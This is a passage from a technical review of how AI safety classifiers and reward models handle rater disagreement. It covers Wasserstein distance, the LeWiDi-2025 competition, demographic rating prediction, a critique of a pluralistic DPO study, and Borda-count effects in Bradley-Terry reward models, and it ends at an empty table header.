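Cross-entropy treats the scores on a scale as unrelated categories. Suppose half of an item's raters give it a 3 and half give it a 4. A model that puts some probability on 2 has made a much smaller mistake than one that puts the same probability on 0. If the two models give 3 and 4 the same probabilities, they get the same cross-entropy loss, because only those probabilities enter the sum.

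Wasserstein distance can. For two distributions on a scale, we first calculate the cumulative share at each score, meaning the share of ratings at that score or lower. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of cumulative shares:

W = sum over scores s of |share of ratings at s or lower − predicted share at s or lower|

This is also the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all of the ratings by one point counts as one unit of work.

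| | Raters | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for scores 0 to 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Cumulative shares | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 1 |
| Cross-entropy | – | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Wasserstein distance | – | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Mean score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The difference can change whether a filter blocks an item. With a cut-off of 2.5 on the mean, the filter would correctly block this item under prediction 1 but allow it under prediction 2.

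Wasserstein distance takes the order of the scores into account but, like the mean, treats the steps between them as equal. A developer who cares most about the difference between 2 and 3 could give that step more weight.

It also depends on having enough raters. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a population is split evenly between ratings of 3 and 4, but the test has only four raters per item. By chance, the four will often split three to one or all agree, so the model would have an average distance of about 0.19 even though its prediction is correct.

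### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition, in which 15 teams predicted disagreement among raters. None of the four datasets is about safety, although the 2023 edition covered hate speech and misogyny.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Options | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
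| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | How far two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | one or more of three labels | 500 | 4 |

In the first task, teams predicted the distribution of ratings for each item. In the second, they predicted each rater's answer. For the two datasets with ordinal scales, the organisers scored the first task by Wasserstein distance and the second by the average error as a share of the scale's range, so lower scores are better on both.

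| System | Sarcasm: distribution | Sarcasm: individuals | Paraphrase: distribution | Paraphrase: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (first overall) | 0.746 | 0.156 | 1.200 | 0.119 |
| DeMeVa (second) | 0.792 | 0.172 | 1.120 | 0.134 |
| twinhter (third) | 0.835 | 0.228 | 0.983 | 0.080 |
| Always the most common answer | 1.170 | 0.239 | 3.231 | 0.362 |
| Random answers | 1.543 | 0.352 | 3.350 | 0.367 |

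Opt-ICL's predictions of a person's sarcasm rating were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale. The paraphrase results are less certain because the test had only 50 items, and the organisers counted the three leading teams as tied at predicting its rating distributions.

All three teams predicted each person's ratings first, then combined the predictions into a distribution. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a language model first on more than 40 datasets with varied answers, then on each competition dataset. They then gave it as many of a person's earlier ratings as would fit into a short prompt, about 29 for sarcasm and 35 for paraphrases. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed GPT-4o ten earlier ratings per person without further training. The twinhter team trained a smaller BERT-based model on pairs of a text and a rater.

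Sorensen and Choi also tested which parts of their system mattered. Including only one earlier rating in the prompt instead of many raised the distance from 0.746 to 0.851 for sarcasm and from 1.20 to 2.27 for paraphrases. Removing the raters' demographic details barely changed it (0.751 and 1.17), but the sarcasm data recorded only age and gender, and the paraphrase data had just four raters. Another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model.

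Ignatev and colleagues also trained a model to minimise Wasserstein distance directly. It scored 0.800 on sarcasm, nearly as good as their GPT-4o system. It did less well on paraphrases, scoring 1.59, where each item has only four ratings on an 11-point scale, so most points on the scale get none. They didn't train the same model with ordinary cross-entropy on the sarcasm data, so the result doesn't show how much it helped to take the order of the ratings into account.

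Their GPT-4o system also tended to predict that everyone would agree about items that looked simple but had split the raters. A safety filter that did the same would be overconfident about the items a developer might want a person to check.

Every rater in the tests had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore can't show how well these systems predict new people's ratings.

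### Majority votes on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues compared three of these approaches on HateXplain, which has three raters per post. They trained one BERT model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. They measured each model's accuracy against the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
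| All posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Posts on which all raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Neither alternative made the model more accurate on disputed posts. The model with separate outputs did worst on them, perhaps because some of its raters had labelled as few as 50 training posts, compared with an average of about 4,800 in the Gab data. It also averaged all its outputs to get a verdict, which can hide minority views reflected in individual outputs. But it was less confident when it was wrong, so a developer could more easily pick out doubtful posts for a person to review.

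Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't repair the damage and that developers need to change how they collect ratings. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because three raters are too few to establish the right answer to a disputed post. Suppose every post splits the population 60:40 between two labels, so that chance alone decides which posts look disputed, and a perfect model always picks the label that 60% prefer. The model would match the raters' majority label on 77% of the posts where all three agree but on only 60% of those where they split 2–1, a 17-point gap even though it is always right about the population.

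The real gaps are 22 to 28 points, and the real data have three labels and posts that vary in how divisive they are. But much of the gap could come from the small number of raters. Accuracy against a majority label also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the split among raters, which is the purpose of soft-label training. A fairer test would collect dozens of ratings for some posts and measure how close each model's probabilities are to the share of raters who chose each label.

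### Predicting ratings from demographics

A jury seat for "a Black woman" suggests that race and gender say something useful about how a person will rate. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much they add. They used five datasets with 2,614 raters in total, including DICES-350, and trained a Llama 3 model to predict each person's rating. In different versions, the model received:

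- only the text
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an ID number for the rater
- the text, the ID and the attributes

Given a rater's ID, the model can learn that person's habits from their ratings of other texts. When the test used new texts but raters seen in training, attributes improved the predictions a little and IDs improved them much more. Adding attributes to the ID made no real difference. On disputed texts, IDs also brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones.

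When the test used raters the model had never seen, the raters' attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how age or race relates to ratings, it should have done better.

Orlikowski and colleagues found a likely explanation when they looked at which raters had benefited from attributes in the first test. The gains were mostly for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater is a multiracial millennial man with a high school education, those attributes identify him as well as an ID number. For people with common combinations, the attributes gave no consistent gain.

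In jury learning, too, some of the improvement from group information may have come from recognising individual raters. The version given only raters' groups reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, but it had up to seven attributes per person, including politics, religion and parenthood, and the test raters had probably also appeared in the training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which attributes helped more than IDs, and IDs made predictions worse than the text alone. The tests by Orlikowski and colleagues covered only four attributes, and all the raters were in the United States. Opinions closely related to the task might predict more, as another study they cite found for sexism. The DICES-350 test had only 86 raters to learn from, too few to show how combinations of four attributes affect ratings, but the result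 was the same on the largest dataset, which had more than 1,000 raters.

Groups can differ in their ratings even when group membership does little to predict an individual's ratings. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points on average, while people within each group typically differ from their group's average by 1 point. Group membership then explains about 2% of the variance, similar to the share explained by rater traits in PluriHarms, and knowing it reduces the typical prediction error by only about 1%. Yet a jury drawn entirely from one group would score items 0.3 points higher on average than a jury from the other, enough to change the verdict on borderline items.

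Jury learning can therefore use groups sensibly, because the attributes only affect who is sampled, while each person's own ratings largely determine their predicted scores. The findings count more strongly against inventing jurors from a description, for example by asking a language model to answer as a Black woman when the dataset contains few or none. Gordon and colleagues' interface avoids this by not creating a jury if too few real raters fit the description.

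Real raters can still be a poor sample of their group. As in the DIVE simulation, drawing a jury 100 times doesn't help if the same few people fill a group's seats every time. A developer could check this by leaving some members of each group out of training and comparing their ratings with the verdict of a jury drawn from the rest. Gordon and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for the same people, which tests the model but not whether a jury represents its group.

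## Fine-tuning language models on ratings from different social groups

The classifiers in the previous section predict ratings, but developers can also use ratings to change how a chatbot writes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's replies depend on who gives the ratings, how many points the scale has and how the developer combines the scores. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, trained seven language models on different versions of the data, and compared the replies. Their best-known finding is that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, though most of that advantage probably has little to do with preserving disagreement.

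### Five judgements about each reply

The items were 1,761 prompts with replies, all related to gender. The prompts came from existing safety and bias tests, including BeaverTails. Wizard-Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering, generated the replies. For each reply, it received either no instruction or one of four: to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. German raters saw machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

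Each person rated five randomly drawn items, so each item had about 3.1 raters. Raters used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to say whether the reply was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings for each dimension. The researchers removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks or giving the same answer on every dimension.

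Raters gave differing scores in about 85% of cases, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as different scores. Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time. Unexpectedly, raters also judged 21% of the emotionally aware replies to be toxic, which can happen when a reply recognises a user's anger and then encourages it.

### What "18% less toxic" means

Ali and colleagues merged the five options into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", then analysed the ratings with a cumulative link mixed model. The table lists every significant effect, and its last column shows how each one would change a 50% chance of agreeing with the statement.

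| Raters | Compared with | Statement | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | The reply is toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | The reply is stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | The reply is sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | The reply is emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black | White | The reply is sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
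| Black | White | The reply is emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | The reply is helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The first row shows that men had 18% lower odds of calling a reply toxic, which the abstract reports as men rating replies "18% less toxic". The reduction is in the odds, not in their scores. Where a woman has a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a comparable man has a 45% chance, and where she has a 20% chance, he has a 17% chance. The figures for conservatives are also changes in odds. They are increases of 27.1% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity, but the abstract gives 27.9% for emotional awareness.

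Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings. Conservatives' odds of calling a reply toxic were 0.94 times those of liberals (p = 0.50), and Black raters' odds were 1.02 times those of white raters (p = 0.88). Living in Germany had no significant effect on ratings for any of the five dimensions.

Seven of the 70 coefficients in the five regressions passed the 5% test, where we would expect three or four to pass by chance. If we apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the published p-values, five remain significant, but the two political effects do not. The evidence that conservatives and liberals judged these replies differently is therefore weak.

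### Direct preference optimization

Ali and colleagues trained the models mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a separate reward model, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train on such pairs without one.

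Their argument starts from the chatbot that reinforcement learning is meant to produce. For each reply, the ideal chatbot's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. Solving this for the reward gives:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

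The constant is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt. It cancels out when we subtract one reply's reward from another's, and the difference is all that matters if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the probability that a person prefers the first reply is σ(first reward − second reward), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The chatbot's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a reward model, and the loss for one pair is:

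loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred reply − log-ratio of the rejected reply])

A reply's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. At the start of training both log-ratios are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between their log-ratios is 1.39. With β = 1, σ is then 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.63, so the probabilities must change much more for the same reduction. Ali and colleagues write the loss without β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

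As with soft labels, a model trained on every rater's preference can learn how raters split. If two of three raters prefer reply A to reply B, the loss is lowest when σ, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B, is two-thirds. So in theory, the model favors one reply less strongly on disputed items than it would if trained on the majority vote.

### Turning scores into pairs

DPO needs comparisons between replies, but the raters scored one reply at a time. Ali and colleagues treated the reply with the better score on a dimension as preferred and the one with the worse score as rejected. They don't explain how they paired the replies.

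Most of the training pairs probably compared scores from different people. Even if the 1,761 items were five replies to each of 352 prompts, only about 2% of raters would have seen two replies to the same prompt. If a lenient rater gives reply A a 2 for toxicity and a strict rater gives reply B a 4, the training pair ranks A as less toxic, although either rater alone might have given both replies the same score. The hate speech project estimated each rater's strictness to avoid this problem, but five ratings per person would give only a rough estimate.

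DPO also ignores the size of the difference between scores. Scores of 1 and 5 produce the same training pair as scores of 4 and 5, and equal scores produce no pair. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what a combined preference measures when several replies to a prompt are acceptable. If two harmless replies score 1 and 2, the model still learns to avoid the one that scored 2.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

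The seven models were versions without safety restrictions and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the researchers trained separate copies on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the replies for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no.

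| Models compared | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on white raters' ratings, minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These are averages over the seven models, with more weight on the more precise estimates. All three are statistically significant but small. The differences in emotional awareness mean that about five more replies in 100 counted as emotionally aware.

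Ali and colleagues attribute the differences to how the groups judge harm and emotional quality. The regression supports this poorly, because it measures how high each group's scores are, while DPO learns mostly from their order. If men give three replies toxicity scores of 1, 2 and 3, and women give the same replies 2, 3 and 4, both groups produce the same training pairs. The two sets of ratings would produce different models only if one group ordered the replies differently, gave more tied scores at one end of the scale, or answered less consistently than the other.

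Lower agreement among conservatives could explain the political difference. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so the conservatives' pairs may have been noisier. But alpha was higher among Black raters (0.44) than among white raters (0.35), and the same for men and women (0.38). The figure for Black raters is also uncertain, because the 138 Black raters gave only 690 toxicity ratings across 1,761 items. By chance, only about 100 items would have had two or more Black raters.

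The difference may also be due to chance. To match the Black raters, the researchers could use no more than about 690 of the white raters' ratings, from people who had mostly seen other items. A different sample of white raters might have produced a model that differed from the first by 0.046. Testing seven models doesn't rule this out, because all seven were trained on the same ratings. Training models on two random halves of one group would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

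### Training for two qualities at once

The group differences in one quality didn't carry over to the other. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings had similar emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Ali and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to each quality. But in their fourth experiment, they compared each trained model with the same model before training and found that the two qualities are closely linked.

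| Training method and ratings | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional awareness | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Training only on emotional awareness ratings reduced toxicity 60% as much as training on toxicity ratings did (the −0.146 is calculated from the published difference between the two). One possible reason is that raters tended to prefer the replies written with empathy or equality in mind, whichever dimension they were scoring. The models could then have learned a generally kinder style from either set of ratings.

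Combining the two sets was worse for toxicity than using the toxicity ratings alone (p = 0.022) and made no clear difference to emotional awareness. Some pairs probably conflicted, since raters often found the same reply both emotionally aware and toxic.

The last row uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers converted toxicity ratings to rewards, from 1 for "strongly disagree" through 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0 for "strongly agree". Unlike DPO, GRPO can therefore use the size of the difference between ratings. But the model writes new replies during training that nobody had rated, and the paper doesn't explain where their rewards came from. DPO's eightfold advantage on toxicity may therefore reflect the reward setup more than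 the algorithms.

### Scales with two, three and five points

For the second experiment, Ali and colleagues converted the five-point toxicity ratings to three-point and two-point scales. The three-point scale merges "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". The two-point scale also drops the neutral ratings. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The five-point reduction is 22% larger than the two-point reduction.

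The paper gives a p-value of 0.0141 for five points against two and 0.0140 for five against three. One of these is probably a misprint, because the difference between five and three is less than half as large as the other and is the only one the paper calls marginal. The advantage of five points over three is therefore uncertain.

A longer scale also gives DPO more training pairs, because fewer comparisons end in a tie. Suppose raters use all five options equally often, and the developer compares one randomly chosen score for each of two replies. The scores differ 80% of the time on five points and 64% of the time on three. On two points, only 32% of the comparisons can be used, because many involve a neutral rating and half of the rest are ties. The real proportions depend on how often raters chose each option. Ali and colleagues don't report how many pairs each version had, so the 22% could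 come from finer distinctions, a larger training set, or both.

The experiment also does not show what would have happened if people had answered on a shorter scale, because every rater saw five options. A yes/no question would have made someone who chose "neutral" pick a side, whereas the two-point version leaves that person out. The researchers acknowledge that merging options may not preserve their meaning and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

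### Does keeping disagreement beat majority voting?

The third experiment compares five ways of handling several toxicity ratings of the same item.

| Rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | about 3.1 per item | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest option | one per item | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | one per item | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | one per item | −0.146 |
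| Only items on which all raters agreed | one each for about 15% of items | −0.039 |

The 53% comes from dividing 0.242 by 0.158, which gives about 1.53. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken alignment by suppressing minority perspectives.

The mean is the best check on this because, like majority voting, it gives one label per item. It achieves 0.071 of the 0.084 advantage, or about 85%. Yet it doesn't preserve disagreement, since scores of 3, 3 and 3 produce the same label as scores of 1, 3 and 5.

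A dissenting rater's score still affects the mean, as Ali and colleagues could point out. If the scores are 1, 1 and 5, the majority label is 1 while the rounded mean is 2. But the mean would move just as far if the 5 were a slip. Averaging helps both when raters make random errors and when they hold different values, so its success doesn't show whether the ratings contained errors or differences in values.

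Majority voting also works badly with so few raters and so many options. Three people choosing at random among five options would all give different answers 48% of the time. Real raters agree more often than that, but ties must still have been common, and an item with only two raters is tied whenever they disagree. Breaking a tie at random means using one rater's score, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater throughout. The median would be a fairer baseline. For scores of 1, 4 and 5, the median is 4, while the majority vote is equally likely to give any of the three.

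Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) show in *RA-DPO* that training on arbitrary labels can make a model worse. They used DPO to train models to decide whether social media posts were sexist, with the majority's answer as the preferred reply. Six people had labelled each post. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.724 before training. Training on 554 posts with unanimous labels raised it to 0.800, but training on 665 posts that had split the raters three to three, and so had no majority answer, lowered it to 0.653.

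Differences in the amount of data are another problem for the 53% figure. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity labels, compared with 1,761 for majority voting and about 260 for full consensus. Wang and colleagues happened to use training sets close to the two larger sizes. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 was 0.522 before training, 0.575 with 1,661 randomly chosen pairs and 0.596 with all 5,536. With a Qwen model of the same size, the scores were 0.524, 0.544 and 0.566. GPT-4o did as well with 1,661 pairs as with all 5,536.

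Small models like those in Ali and colleagues' study may therefore gain from more pairs even if the pairs preserve no disagreement. The comparison is loose, because choosing between two labels is easier than writing a reply, and because the larger sets in the sexism study contained new posts, which usually teach a model more than extra ratings of old ones. The small models' gains in the sexism study were also fragile. Changing only the cut-off at which the untrained Llama model answered "sexist" raised its F1 to 0.604.

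Another disadvantage of requiring full consensus is that it keeps only the easy items. With 554 training pairs, the Llama model did worse on unanimous posts than on a random selection (0.512 against 0.543), while the Qwen model did about equally well on both. The very small effect of consensus filtering in Ali and colleagues' experiment could be due to having few items, having only easy ones, or both.

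The mathematics of DPO also makes it hard to attribute the 53% to preserved disagreement, because keeping every rating gives extra weight to the comparisons on which people agree. At the start of training, every preference pair pushes the model equally hard. Two preferences for reply A and one for reply B therefore push it towards A about as hard as the single pair from a majority vote, while three preferences for A push it three times as hard.

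A simple control would be to repeat each majority label three times, so that both training sets had about the same number of examples. Another would be to use only a random third of the individual ratings. The single-rater condition comes close to the second control, and it performed slightly worse than majority voting.

Evidence also suggests that some disagreement in preference data is noise. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is and adjusts DPO accordingly. It was tested on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters who often disagreed. The win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 39.3% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare replies with those of a reference model. A higher win rate doesn't show whether the raters it scored as less reliable were careless or held minority views, so this approach carries the same risk as selecting raters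 who conform.

### One judge for every group

All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Ali and colleagues had two human experts assess 50 replies, and average agreement with the model was 85%. They don't say what counts as agreement on a toxicity score that can take any value from 0 to 1. With only 50 replies, the 85% figure is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

If GPT-4o-mini were equally strict about every reply, the comparisons between models would still be sound. It would be a bigger problem if its strictness depended on the kind of reply. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models' strictness about hate speech varied with the group a comment targeted. A judge might also treat remarks about women and men differently, which would matter here because every prompt was about gender.

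The starting models also limit the results. They had few safeguards, so almost any training towards politer replies could make a large difference, while a chatbot that already refuses most toxic requests has less room to improve. Two of the seven were also very weak, scoring 23.6% and 24.8% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer, so developers needn't choose between safety and inclusivity. But lower toxicity doesn't show that groups are fairly represented. Keeping every rating gives each group the same share of the training data as it had in the sample, and about 68% of the raters were white and 13% were Black, while 587 described themselves as liberal or rather liberal and 208 were on the conservative side. The tests also used only the model's most likely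 wording for each reply. If two-thirds of the raters prefer one kind of reply, a model trained on all their ratings will usually produce that kind every time, as would a model trained on the majority vote, so users won't see the disagreement in the training data.

Using one judge also makes the comparison between groups misleading. Suppose men are more tolerant of blunt replies, and a model trained on their ratings writes more bluntly. GPT-4o-mini would score that model as more toxic even though it represents the men's views accurately, so the score would not show that women's ratings are better training data. To find out whether each model represents its group, the researchers would need to have women and men rate replies from both models and check whether each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings.

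## Reward models and voting rules for people who disagree

Ali and colleagues trained chatbots directly on pairs of replies, but many developers first use such pairs to train a reward model. A standard reward model gives each reply one number. When raters disagree, that number combines their opinions, even if the developer never chose a rule for combining them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an implicit aggregation rule.

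### The Bradley-Terry model

Standard reward models rely on the same Bradley-Terry model of people's choices as direct preference optimization. Written out for replies A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is 50% if their rewards are equal and 73% if A's reward is higher by 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best fit puts A's reward above B's by log(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85.

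The model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards and that differences in their choices are random. It learns a lead of 0.85 for A whether every rater picks A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always pick A and the other 30% always pick B because they find A dangerous. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the lead. Direct preference optimization has the same limitation.

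### Borda count against average severity

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by Borda count, an old voting rule, when it is fitted without data on who gave each judgement. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another reply.

By the end of training, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from a small difference caused by the penalty that keeps rewards finite. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so replies that win more often get higher rewards.

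In an invented example, ten raters give three possible replies harm scores from 0 to 4 and always prefer the less harmful one.

| Reply | Score from seven raters | Score from three raters | Borda count | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.7 |

Suppose ten raters compare three replies, P, Q and R. Seven mildly prefer P to Q, while the other three find P completely harmful. P beats each of the other replies 70% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.7. Q beats P 30% of the time and always beats R, so its Borda count is (0.3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65. The reward model would rank P first, although Q has a much lower average harm score.

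Borda count uses only the order in which each rater ranks the replies. If the three raters had given P a 2 instead of a 4, they would still have ranked it last, and every comparison would have come out the same. But P's average harm score would have been 0.6, the lowest of any reply. So you can't tell from the comparisons which reply has the lowest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, however many comparisons it has. A model trained to predict the scores themselves by least squares would learn the average.

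A developer who has only comparisons between replies may still find one that is nearly the best on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes research on "distortion", a measure of how much average welfare is lost by choosing from comparisons alone.

Borda count also depends on which other replies are available. If we add a reply S that the seven raters score 3 and the three raters score 2, every rater prefers Q to both R and S, and Q's Borda count rises to 0.77. P stays at 0.70, so Q now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about P or Q. The seven raters could make P win again by pretending that Q was the worst of the four, which would lower Q's count to 0.30. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

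The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally likely to come up. Many datasets have only two replies per prompt, and with two replies Borda count is the same as a majority vote. If hidden disagreement is random noise that affects every reply in the same way, Borda count and the average usually produce the same order. A rater's strictness also doesn't affect a comparison, because it raises the harm scores of both replies.

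### Rewards with a mean and a variance

One alternative is to predict a range of rewards for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions, one that outputs a mean and a variance and one that outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced rewards. The first replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

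Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is 2, B's mean is 1 and both variances are 1, raters prefer A 76% of the time. If A's variance is 9 instead, they prefer it only 62% of the time. The model can therefore distinguish a reply that everyone finds fairly good from one that some people love and others hate.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters compared half of the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The models had no information about which goal applied, but their outputs still showed that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in rewards when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both.

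A developer can use the spread to be cautious, for instance by scoring each reply at the 1st percentile of its rewards instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The standard model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks. The version with evenly spaced rewards did so for 32.1% when it used the mean and for 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile.

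However, a variance learned from comparisons is hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 fit the data exactly as well as means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. Nobody can tell from the comparisons which values are right, or whether a given variance is large.

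They solve this by adding two "anchor" labels per reply, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3, and a reply is above the low one 84% of the time and above the high one 50% of the time. If its quality is normally distributed, the 50% means that the mean is 3, and the 84% means that the low threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. If the reply were above the low threshold 98% of the time instead, the mean would still be 3 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

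Ordinal harm scores could supply such anchors directly, since the percentage of raters who score an item at least 1 and the percentage who score it at least 3 could each serve as one. Fang and colleagues instead took their anchors from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. Those anchors came from one automatic score per reply, so they don't record how people disagreed.

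On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the model with anchors from the existing reward model was 82.1% accurate, the same design without anchors was 73.2% accurate, and a Bradley-Terry model was 71.7% accurate. All three were trained on MultiPref, a general preference dataset. The gain could come from the better-defined variance or from the knowledge of the model that supplied the anchors. On a second benchmark, a version with anchors from a language model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

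### Rewards as a distribution over levels

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent raters who split between 0 and 4. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each reply a probability for every level from 1 to 9. It takes these from the probabilities a language model assigns to the digits. The probability that A beats B is then the probability that A's level is higher:

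P(A preferred to B) = sum over levels s of P(A has level s) × P(B has a level below s)

The researchers also labelled replies as bad, normal or good, and trained the model to put most of its probability on levels 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks without these labels and 73.9% with them, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. The labels had a larger effect on calibration, cutting the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

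The calibration test had one correct label per reply, and training pushes preferred replies towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, so good calibration doesn't mean that the nine probabilities match the opinions of nine groups of people. The paper argues that the model can represent disagreement between raters, but its main experiments don't compare the predicted distributions with repeated human ratings.

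Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do make this comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by the prompt and reply, to produce a set of rewards. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape. They used Wasserstein distance and two measures that ignore the order of the scores to compare this distribution with the ratings in HelpSteer2, where several people rated each reply from 0 to 4.

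| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein distance | Correctness: Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
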